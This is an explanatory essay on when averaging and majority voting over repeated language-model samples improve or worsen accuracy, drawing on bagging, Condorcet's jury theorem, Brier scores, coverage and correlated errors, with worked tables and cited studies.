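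Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, study this problem in surveys that use a language model in place of people. In their illustration, the true proportion is 40% but the model's simulated responses average 60%. With about 18 or more simulated responses, the interval around that average no longer contains 40%. They propose taking similar questions that people have already answered and finding the largest number of simulated responses at which the intervals still contain the human results often enough. Stopping at that number keeps the interval wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty, but it does not move the estimate closer to 40%.

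### Bagging and poor classifiers

Leo Breiman noticed the same difference between averages and votes in *Bagging Predictors* (1996). The paper introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which draws many random samples, with replacement, from one set of training data and trains a separate predictor on each. It then averages the predictors' outputs if they are numbers and takes a vote if they are categories.

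Bagging usually worked well. In Breiman's tests with decision trees, it reduced classification errors by 6% to 77%, depending on the data set. On one simulated set, the error rate fell from 29.1% to 19.3%, and the lowest possible rate was 14%.

For numerical predictions, Breiman used the convexity argument to prove that an ideal average over predictors trained on independent data sets has a squared error no larger than its members' average squared error. For categories, he found no such guarantee and warned that "poor predictors can be transformed into worse ones". His condition for improvement is that the predictor be "order-correct" on an input, meaning it chooses the best category more often than any other. Domingos later pointed out that this is equivalent to zero bias under his own definition.

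In Breiman's example, the first of two categories is correct 90% of the time for a given input. A predictor that chooses the first category with probability 0.6 is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, and a vote among many such predictors raises this to 90%. If the predictor instead chooses the first category with probability 0.4, it is right 42% of the time, and a vote lowers this to 10%. Nalbantov and Ivanov (2021), in *Optimal Linear Combination of Classifiers*, derive a general formula for such uncertain outcomes, in which the uncertainty shrinks the effects of bias and variance but does not reverse them.

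Bagging presumably helped so consistently because the trees were order-correct on most inputs. Domingos's experiments on 30 data sets fit this explanation. He tested boosting, another way of combining classifiers, and found that on average it cut the error due to variance by 3.0 percentage points on examples where the main prediction was right. Where the main prediction was wrong, it removed only 0.5 points of helpful variance. Combining predictors improves accuracy when most of their disagreement is on questions they tend to get right.

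Even for numbers, the convexity argument guarantees only how an average compares with its own members, so the average can still predict worse than a model trained differently. In one of Breiman's simulations, bagged linear regressions that used nearly all the variables predicted worse than a single ordinary regression. Each bagged regression had learned from a resample that left out about 37% of the original cases, while the ordinary regression had used all of them.

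### Whether the scoring rule is to blame

In the estimation example, averaging looks worse mostly because of the choice of cutoff. The average of 25 estimates has a smaller root-mean-square error than a single estimate, but it scores worse with a cutoff of 8. The estimates are the same under both scoring rules, and a user who can tolerate an error of 12 has no reason to mind missing that cutoff.

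It does not work for votes. Take the two-question test again, code the correct answer as 1 and the other answer as 0, and score everything by squared error:

| Output | Success rate 0.9 | Success rate 0.3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Average of very many samples | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Majority vote of very many samples | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The average improves on a single sample for both questions, as convexity guarantees. The vote does worse than a single sample overall, even under squared error, because it has to return a single answer. It does this by rounding the average, which turns 0.3 into 0, and the convexity guarantee does not apply to the rounded result.

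Often that is unavoidable. A pharmacist has to dispense one drug or another, and no useful answer lies halfway between options B and C on an exam. Right-or-wrong scoring suits these cases, as well as measurements with a real tolerance, such as those of a part that either fits or does not. Squared error suits quantities for which a near miss is nearly as good as a hit and a large miss is disproportionately bad, like the number of meals to order for a conference. Neither rule suits cases where one mistake is much worse than the other. Domingos gives the example of classifying a cancer patient as healthy, and extends his formula to such cases when there are two categories.

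### Averaging probability forecasts

When the user can act on a probability, rounding is unnecessary. The usual measure of a forecast for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Because the error is squared, the convexity guarantee applies, and the Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores.

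People want forecasts to be *calibrated* as well as to score well. Events given a probability of 80% should happen about 80% of the time, but averaging calibrated forecasts can produce one that is not calibrated. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two forecasters each see an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But because two independent clues agree, the event happens 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time, so the average is underconfident.

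The average still has the better Brier score, 0.131 against 0.160 for either forecaster alone. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that greater disagreement between calibrated forecasters both increases their average's gain in score and makes the average more underconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that averaging tends to make forecasts less sharp, which harms calibration if the originals were calibrated but helps it if they were overconfident.

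A common correction pushes the average away from 50%. *Platt scaling*, in the form used for language-model forecasts, multiplies the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of √3, a forecast of 70% becomes 81% and 30% becomes 19%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that this improved the Brier score of averaged language-model forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same correction worsened the score of another set of averaged forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

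The two-clue example suggests one reason results might differ. Moving the average away from 50% makes sense if the forecasts are based on different evidence, because their agreement then adds information. If two samples from one model are based on the same evidence, the second 80% is no reason to move to 94%. The correction also makes the forecast worse whenever the average is on the wrong side of 50%. If a model gives 70% to an event that does not happen, moving the forecast to 81% worsens its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.66.

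## The answer a majority vote converges to

When a user needs one answer instead of a probability, it matters which answer the vote settles on as the number of samples grows. The Marquis de Condorcet studied a version of this problem for juries in 1785. His theorem explains why voting can work so well, and its premises show how voting can fail with a language model.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

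As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem has three premises:

- There are two possible answers, one of which is correct.
- The votes are independent, so whether one vote is right gives no information about the others.
- Every vote has the same probability q of being right, and q is above one half.

The theorem concludes that a larger (odd) number of votes makes the majority more likely to be right, and that this probability approaches 1.

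The limit follows from the law of large numbers, by which the share of correct votes approaches q as independent votes accumulate. Suppose q is 0.6. The majority is wrong only if at most half of the votes are correct, which puts their share at least 0.1 below q. The probability of such a shortfall goes to zero as the number of votes grows. The same argument works for any q above one half, with the gap between q and one half in place of 0.1.

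If q is below one half, the wrong answer has a probability above one half, and the same argument shows that the majority is almost certain to choose it. With q = 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three votes, 75.3% with eleven and about 98% with 101. With q = 0.4, the figures are 35.2%, 24.7% and about 2%. If q is exactly one half, the majority is right half the time, regardless of the number of votes.

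To see why every enlargement helps when q is above one half, consider what two extra votes can change. Start with 2m − 1 votes, so that a majority needs m. Two more votes can reverse the result only if the winning side leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other side. The probability that they turn a wrong majority into a right one is C × q^(m+1) × (1 − q)^m, where C is the number of ways to choose m votes out of 2m − 1. The probability that they turn a right majority into a wrong one is C × q^m × (1 − q)^(m+1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in accuracy:

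gain = C × [q(1 − q)]^m × (2q − 1)

For q = 0.6 and m = 1, this is 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. The factor 2q − 1 determines whether the change is positive or negative, and q(1 − q) determines how quickly the changes shrink as the vote grows. Liu (2026) starts from this formula in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* to classify all the ways in which accuracy can change with the size of a vote. Only odd sizes matter here, because an even-sized vote with ties broken by a coin flip is exactly as accurate as a vote with one fewer answer.

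### Why a benchmark average cannot replace q

In the theorem, q is the chance of a correct vote on one particular question. A benchmark average would give q only if each vote were on a new question drawn at random from the benchmark, but in practice all the votes are on the same question. So a model's 60% score on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions does not justify setting q = 0.6 and concluding that a large enough vote would get nearly every question right.

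In the earlier two-question test, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the independence premise fails if we pick one of the questions at random. The first sample is right 60% of the time, but if it is wrong, we are probably looking at the harder question, and a second sample is right only 37.5% of the time. The votes are independent if we fix the question, along with the model and prompt, but then the third premise fails on the harder question, where q is 0.3.

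The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dilemma for human voters. Their votes are plausibly independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences several of them, such as the evidence they have all seen. Sometimes that evidence is misleading, and then most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible and treats it as a reason to doubt the premises.

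Liu illustrates how little the average reveals with five sets of two-answer questions, all with a single-sample accuracy of 75%. As votes are added, accuracy stays constant on one set, falls quickly on another, and rises slowly on a third. On the remaining two it changes direction. Simple examples with the same average already differ widely:

| Success rates in the set | 1 sample | 3 | 5 | 11 | Very many |
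|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 on every question | 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 1 on three quarters of the questions, 0 on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 on 60% of the questions, 0.375 on the rest | 75% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.8% | 60% |

Condorcet's theorem describes only the first row.

### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, the law of large numbers applies to each answer separately. Each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote converges to the most probable answer, called the modal answer. If two answers are exactly tied for the highest probability, the vote never settles and picks each half the time.

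How fast this happens depends on the gap γ between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If there are A possible answers, a vote over n samples returns the modal answer with a probability of at least

1 − (A − 1) × exp(−nγ²/2)

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They compare the modal answer with one rival, scoring each sample +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least γ per sample, so the rival can match or beat the modal answer only if the total over n samples falls at least nγ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities with a limited range, shows that this has probability at most exp(−nγ²/2). Adding this bound over all A − 1 rivals gives the formula. Halving the gap quadruples the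 number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

The correct answer plays no part in this argument. Compare two questions:

- On the first, the correct answer has a probability of 30%, and seven wrong answers have 10% each.
- On the second, the correct answer has a probability of 40%, one wrong answer has 45%, and the other 15% is scattered over so many answers that none is likely to appear twice.

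| Samples | First question (correct answer at 30%) | Second question (correct answer at 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 43.4% | 44.7% |
| 100 | over 97% | about 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 4% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

A single sample is more likely to be correct on the second question, but a large vote gets the first question right and the second wrong. A vote can therefore still be right when the model's success rate is below one half, if its errors are spread across different wrong answers. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a jury theorem for this case in 2001, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The theorem requires only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

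On the second question, accuracy rises slightly before it falls, which cannot happen on a single question with only two answers. A vote over a few samples eliminates most of the scattered mistakes, which helps both leading answers. The effect of the wrong answer's five-point lead takes many more samples to show. At 40 samples, the number Wang and colleagues used in their main experiments, accuracy is still about 37%, so someone who stopped there could easily miss that it falls toward zero as more samples are added.

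Scattered errors matter a great deal in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH-500 benchmark) from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The model's success rate was above one half on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%, so more than half of the vote's correct answers came from problems that the model usually got wrong. Counting only the problems with q above one half would have badly underestimated the vote's accuracy.

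### The limit over a set of questions

Averaging the limits for single questions over a set of two-answer questions gives:

accuracy of a very large vote = share of questions with q above ½ + half the share with q equal to ½

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* derives this formula for language models. A counterpart of the formula applies to juries, with the circumstances jurors might face in place of the questions. For questions with more than two possible answers, the limit is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct, apart from ties.

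A very large majority vote is more accurate than a single sample only if, across the whole question set, it removes more stray errors than lucky correct answers. This follows from the net variance in Domingos's formula.

Voting can change accuracy most on questions where q is close to one half. It can add only five points when q is 0.95, but it can remove 45 when q is 0.45. A model that answers most questions correctly and very consistently therefore gains little from voting, and a fairly small number of questions with q just below one half can cancel that gain.

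A majority vote that is more accurate than a single sample in the limit may still be less accurate at some intermediate size. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann found a condition that rules this out for juries. For a set of two-answer questions, the model's success rate must be ½ + d on at least as many questions as it is ½ − d, for every distance d. Accuracy then never falls as the vote grows, although it stays below 100% if the model is wrong more often than right on some questions.

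This follows from the gain formula. The success rates 0.7 and 0.3 give the same value of q(1 − q) but opposite values of 2q − 1. Each added pair of votes therefore raises accuracy on a question at 0.7 by as much as it lowers accuracy on a question at 0.3, and the two average 50% at every size. If questions at 0.7 outnumber those at 0.3, the unmatched ones raise the set's average accuracy with each added pair. Liu proves that under this condition each gain is also no larger than the one before. A set can thus include many questions that the model tends to get wrong and still benefit from every enlargement of the vote. A benchmark of questions chosen because models get them wrong would probably violate the condition.

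### Mixtures of easy and hard questions

If the condition fails, accuracy can change direction. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) explained this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* with a model of a benchmark with two kinds of two-answer question. A share α are easy, with a success rate p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with a success rate p₂ below one half.

Suppose that 60% of the questions have a success rate of 0.85 and 40% have a success rate of 0.4.

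| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 69.7% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The first few votes remove most of the errors on the easy questions, so further votes add little there. Accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling for much longer because each sample's chance of being correct is close to one half. With 21 samples, the vote is no more accurate than a single sample. In the limit, voting gains nine points (0.6 × 0.15) by removing stray errors on the easy questions and loses 16 points (0.4 × 0.4) by removing lucky correct answers on the hard ones, for a net loss of seven points.

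The best size for the vote follows from the gain formula. When two votes are added to 2m − 1, the change in accuracy over the whole set is

C × {α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^m − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^m}

The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Accuracy peaks where the two balance. Solving for m and doubling it gives the formula of Chen and colleagues for the best number of samples, up to rounding:

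2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the example, this is 2 × log(5.25) / log(1.88), or about 5.2. The change is positive from one sample to three and from three to five, but negative from five to seven, so five is best. Chen and colleagues tried the formula on 15 simulated mixtures and reported that it predicted the best number, which ranged from 1 to 30, each time. These tests confirm the algebra but are not evidence about real benchmarks, because the simulated questions had exactly the two success rates that the formula assumes.

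The formula applies only to mixtures where accuracy rises and then falls. There are three other shapes, and two comparisons determine which one occurs. The first is whether accuracy goes up or down when the vote grows from one sample to three. It goes up if the easy share α is above a threshold:

threshold = p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂) / [p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1)]

Chen and colleagues write this threshold as 1 − 1/t. The second comparison is which group's success rate is closer to one half. That group has the larger value of q(1 − q), so its changes die out more slowly and eventually outweigh the other group's. If p₁ + p₂ is above 1, the hard questions are closer to one half, and accuracy must eventually fall. If the sum is below 1, the easy questions are closer, and accuracy must eventually rise.

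| p₁ and p₂ | Threshold | Easy share | 1 sample | 3 | 5 | 7 | Very many | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.4 | 35% | 60% | 67.0% | 70.4% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 60% | Rises, then falls |
| 0.85 and 0.4 | 35% | 30% | 53.5% | 52.8% | 51.4% | 49.9% | 30% | Falls throughout |
| 0.65 and 0.1 | 51% | 60% | 43.0% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 48.1% | 60% | Rises throughout |
| 0.65 and 0.1 | 51% | 40% | 32.0% | 30.4% | 31.1% | 32.2% | 40% | Falls, then rises |

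If p₁ + p₂ is exactly 1, the changes in the two groups shrink at the same rate, so accuracy never changes direction. The conditions printed in the paper for the four shapes differ from these and contain an error. They imply that accuracy in the first row rises throughout, but in the paper's own simulations, accuracy for this mixture peaks at five samples.

The last row shows that testing with only a few samples can also make voting look worse than it is. A developer who tried three samples would see accuracy drop and might give up on voting, even though seven samples would do slightly better than one and a very large number would raise accuracy by eight points.

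Chen and colleagues also looked for these shapes in a real model. They asked GPT-3.5 each of 151 high-school physics questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU 400 times, at a temperature of 0.1, and simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from the stored answers. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers per vote increased. The same happened on 500 factual claims that the model had to classify as supported, refuted or one of two kinds of undecided. A large vote got one claim right because the correct verdict had a probability of 67%, but got another wrong because the correct verdict had a probability of only 34%, against 56% for a wrong one.

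When they separated the physics questions into easy and hard ones, accuracy rose on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones. This illustrates the explanation but hardly tests it, since they define a question as easy if a very large vote gets it right. The result is also mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and the best number of samples depends on how often a particular model gets particular questions right. A newer model could peak at a different number of samples on the same benchmark, or have no peak at all.

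In a second method, the model first reviewed each answer and discarded those it judged wrong. The vote then converges to the most likely answer among those that pass the review, and that answer can also be wrong. On the physics questions, this method's accuracy fell at first and then rose.

Real benchmarks contain questions of many difficulty levels, so accuracy can change direction more than once as samples are added to the vote. Liu constructs a set of questions on which it does so infinitely often, though the rises and falls never total more than 50 percentage points. With five samples per question, a developer can estimate the accuracy of votes of up to five samples. But Liu proves that two sets of questions can produce identical results in every such test and still differ in accuracy for larger votes, no matter how many questions are tested. Predicting the accuracy of a larger vote precisely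 therefore requires an assumption about how the success rates are distributed, although even two samples per question put bounds on the possible gain.

### Coverage and selection

Repeated sampling looks much better when measured by *coverage*, the chance that at least one sample is correct. On a single question, coverage equals 1 − (1 − q)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows, as long as the model has any chance of producing the correct answer. On the earlier question, with the correct answer at 40% and a wrong one at 45%, ten samples have a coverage of 99.4%, even though a very large vote is almost always wrong. Adding samples beyond the first few on this question raises coverage but makes the vote less likely to select the correct answer.

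Bay and Yearick measured this difference by reanalysing published sets of samples from Llama models:

| Benchmark and model | One sample | Large vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 8 billion parameters | 77% | 87% | 100% with 10,000 samples |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 70 billion parameters | 93% | 97% | 100% with 10,000 samples |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500), 1 billion parameters | 27% | 45% | 88% with 256 samples |

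For the smallest model, the vote barely improved after about 64 samples, while coverage continued to rise. On 43% of the problems, the correct answer was among the 256 samples but the vote did not select it. Despite the paper's title, average accuracy in these data levelled off and did not fall. Mathematically, additional samples make the vote less accurate on individual questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, but in these averages, gains on other questions offset that loss.

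Using a benchmark average in place of q is also a mistake when predicting coverage. With q = 0.27, the formula predicts that 256 samples will almost always include a correct one, but the measured coverage was 88%. On the hardest problems, the success rate was so low that even 256 attempts often failed. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average can only overestimate coverage.

High coverage is useful only to someone who can recognize the correct answer, for example by running a program against a reliable set of tests. It is also weak evidence of ability when there are few possible answers. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the correct one 99% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two samples that disagree always include the correct answer, but the disagreement doesn't help identify it.

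## Independence of repeated samples and why wrong answers coincide

The formulas for majority votes assume independent samples. Repeated samples from a language model are independent in one sense but not in another, and confusing the two senses makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

### Two senses of independence

Suppose we fix the model, the prompt and the question. Each run draws its own random numbers and has no access to the other runs' answers, so if one sample is wrong, the chance that the next is wrong is still 1 − q. Statisticians call this *conditional independence* because it holds when we fix everything the samples share.

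We usually do not know q, so we can learn something about the next sample from the first. In the earlier two-question test, for example, the second sample was more likely to be wrong if the first was wrong. The samples are correlated because both depend on how well this model handles this question, not because one influenced the other.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. He was writing about memory. A person who checks a remembered train time by picturing the timetable is only comparing one memory with another, which confirms nothing unless the picture is correct. A second copy of the paper can expose a printing fault in the first, but not a reporter's mistake, which is in every copy. Similarly, a second sample from a model can expose a random slip, but not an error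 that the model makes nearly every time.

Conditional independence can fail if the software reuses random numbers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested for such failures in small models by putting a whole set of questions to a model 30 to 100 times and checking whether some questions tended to be answered correctly on the same passes. Ali found no sign of this in 12 experiments where every answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the random draws). A clear pattern appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed, since a random number that selects "B" on one question tends to select "B" on others too. The pattern also appeared when the questions in a pass shared a set of worked examples that changed from pass to pass. The test could have missed a dependence among only a few questions, but it supports treating separately seeded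 samples as conditionally independent.

### A jury with one body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out what happens to Condorcet's theorem when voters share their information. Condorcet's independence premise requires that the truth itself be the last thing that influences all the votes. In a courtroom, the truth (guilty or not) affects the evidence, and the evidence affects every juror. Their model has three assumptions:

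- The votes depend on the truth only through the evidence.
- Once we fix the evidence, the votes are independent.
- Every body of evidence has an ideal verdict, the one that the best possible reading supports, and each juror reaches it with a probability above one half.

Evidence is misleading if its ideal verdict is wrong. Dietrich and List give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to a crime scene. By the law of large numbers, the majority of a very large jury almost certainly reaches the ideal verdict, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

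Suppose the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases and each juror reaches the ideal verdict 80% of the time. A single juror is then right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The table compares such jurors with others who are also right 74% of the time but each have independent evidence.

| Jurors | Same evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| 11 | 89.1% | 95.9% |
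| 101 | 90.0% | over 99.9% |

In earlier models of dependent jurors, such as those with an influential opinion leader, adding jurors usually still led toward certainty, but more slowly. In this model, the limit is below certainty, and adding jurors cannot raise it. Discussion among the jurors does not remove the limit either, because anything they hear before voting counts as shared evidence.

We can apply this to repeated sampling by treating the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the prompt and the question as the body of evidence. The first two assumptions then hold almost automatically, but the third often fails. A mathematics problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so the ideal verdict is correct and the theorem would predict that a very large vote is always right. Yet the small Llama model's vote was wrong on 55% of competition problems. The accuracy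 of a vote among samples is capped at the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, which can be much lower than the share on which the evidence supports the correct answer.

Jurors are different people, so their misreadings of the evidence can cancel out. Repeated samples are more like one juror who rereads the same file and may misread it the same way each time. Rewording a prompt can change the most common answer without adding any facts, which should not happen if the vote already finds the best reading of the evidence. The comparison with jurors also weakens if each run can search for documents, since the runs may then find different evidence.

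### The effective number of samples

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. They learn less about a city from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five people from different households. The standard correction, which Leslie Kish set out in a 1965 textbook, converts the number of correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones.

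Score each sample 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let s be the single-sample accuracy and r the correlation between two samples on the same question, when we choose the question at random. Each score has a variance of s(1 − s), and each pair of scores has a covariance of r × s(1 − s). The total of n scores contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the total = n × s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

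Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct samples. With N independent samples, that variance would be s(1 − s)/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives:

effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r.

| Samples per question | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
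| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

Bay and Yearick apply this formula to repeated sampling. If samples are conditionally independent, r comes entirely from differences in difficulty and equals the variance of q across questions divided by s(1 − s). They found that r ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks, so the ceiling was about two. With r = 0.5, drawing 256 samples on each of 500 questions takes 128,000 runs but measures accuracy about as precisely as asking 1,000 different questions once each. Someone who treated all 128,000 results as independent would report a margin of error about eleven times too small.

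This limit applies when we use the benchmark as a sample to estimate how the model would do on questions of the same kind. If we care only about the benchmark's 500 questions, their difficulty is fixed, and every extra answer we sample makes the estimate more precise.

The formula does not measure how well a vote chooses an answer, and Bay and Yearick distinguish the limit on effective samples from the limit on the vote's accuracy. They compared five sessions of 256 samples per problem and estimated the correlation within a problem at about 0.0007, which would put the ceiling above 1,000 effective samples. The vote still stopped improving after about 64 samples because it had settled on the most common answer to each problem, and many of those answers were wrong.

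Two sets of two-answer questions show that r cannot predict the result of a vote:

| Success rates in the set | Single-sample accuracy | r | Ceiling on effective samples | Accuracy of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on the rest | 60% | 0.375 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 0.75 on 80% of the questions, 0 on the rest | 60% | 0.375 | 2.7 | 80% |

A majority vote of three independent samples, each with a success rate of 0.6, would be right 64.8% of the time. That is higher than the accuracy of a large vote on the first set and lower than on the second, so a large vote on either set is not equivalent to a vote of two or three independent samples.

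To choose an answer, Bay and Yearick suggest drawing a number of samples on the order of the *effective number of answers*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. The median effective number was about 13 for the small Llama model. The suggestion is only a rough guide, because how quickly a vote converges depends on the gap between the two leading answers. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the effective number is about 2, but a vote needs thousands of samples to pick the leader reliably.

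### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

A vote can overcome a low success rate if the wrong answers differ from one another, so it matters how often they coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether written reasoning affects how often this happens. Models trained to reason usually differ from other models in size, training data and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because the same weights can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning.

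Althoubi compared the two modes at 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and also tested four other models. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

The main measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples on the same question give the same answer. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with three answering 12, two answering 15 and one answering 20. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered ways to pick two of them. In 3 × 2 = 6 of these both answers are 12, and in 2 × 1 = 2 both are 15, so the index is 8/30, or 0.27. The index would be 1 if all six answers were the same and 0 if all were different. Althoubi averaged the index over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

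| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

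In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on, with a median increase of 0.13. If reasoning made no difference, the probability of seeing an increase in all ten would be 1 in 1,024. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies, because the comparisons involve only two sets of weights, and four of the increases were small enough that each could be due to chance.

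Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they got different questions wrong with it on than with it off. At the smaller model size, 25 MATH-500 questions had two or more errors with reasoning on, against 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that had at least two errors in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and the other nine all showed an increase, with a median of 0.12.

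The study also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on the mathematics benchmarks, for example from 522 to 339 on MATH-500 for the smaller model. This is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as scattered.

Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which matching wrong answers could outvote the correct one. The share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The reduction was largest on the mathematics benchmarks and smallest on GPQA-Diamond, where the share for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 47.0% to 33.9%.

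On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points for the four configurations with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four without. The reasoning group had less room to improve because it already scored about 95% or more with one sample. In both groups, voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%. For the Qwen models alone, it closed about 30% of the gap both with and without reasoning. On the other four benchmarks combined, it closed 16% of the gap with reasoning and 9% without.

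A more direct test uses only questions where some samples, but fewer than half, are correct. Voting found the correct answer on 9.8% of these for the reasoning group and 14.4% for the other group. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Althoubi therefore has good evidence that reasoning makes errors coincide, but has not shown that this makes voting less useful overall.

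Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident samples, using signals like the probability of the answer or the length of the reasoning, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None did significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted vote returned the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

These results do not necessarily conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that variance makes up a larger share of error when a model reasons for longer. They compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not reasoning with no reasoning. Turning reasoning on could make errors more alike even if the longest chains of reasoning still end in the most varied answers.

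### How much agreement a fixed preference explains

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, independent samples will often agree on it. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers such a fixed preference can explain.

From runs of 32 or 50 votes on a question, they selected those in which the most frequent answer was wrong. For each one, they used the other runs on the same question to estimate the probability of the correct answer and of each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and kept the simulated runs in which the most frequent answer was also wrong. Their coverage ratio is the average agreement in the simulated runs divided by the average agreement in the real ones. (This is unrelated to coverage in the sense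 of finding at least one correct sample.) A ratio of 1 means that a fixed preference explains all of the agreement.

The ratio falls below 1 if the preference changes from run to run. Suppose half the runs on a question give 90% of their votes to the answer 12, the other half give 90% to the answer 15, and the remaining votes scatter. Over many runs, 12 and 15 each get about 45% of the votes. A simulated run of 50 votes has an average agreement of about 50%, while every real run has 90%. The ratio is therefore about 0.56.

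| Models | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

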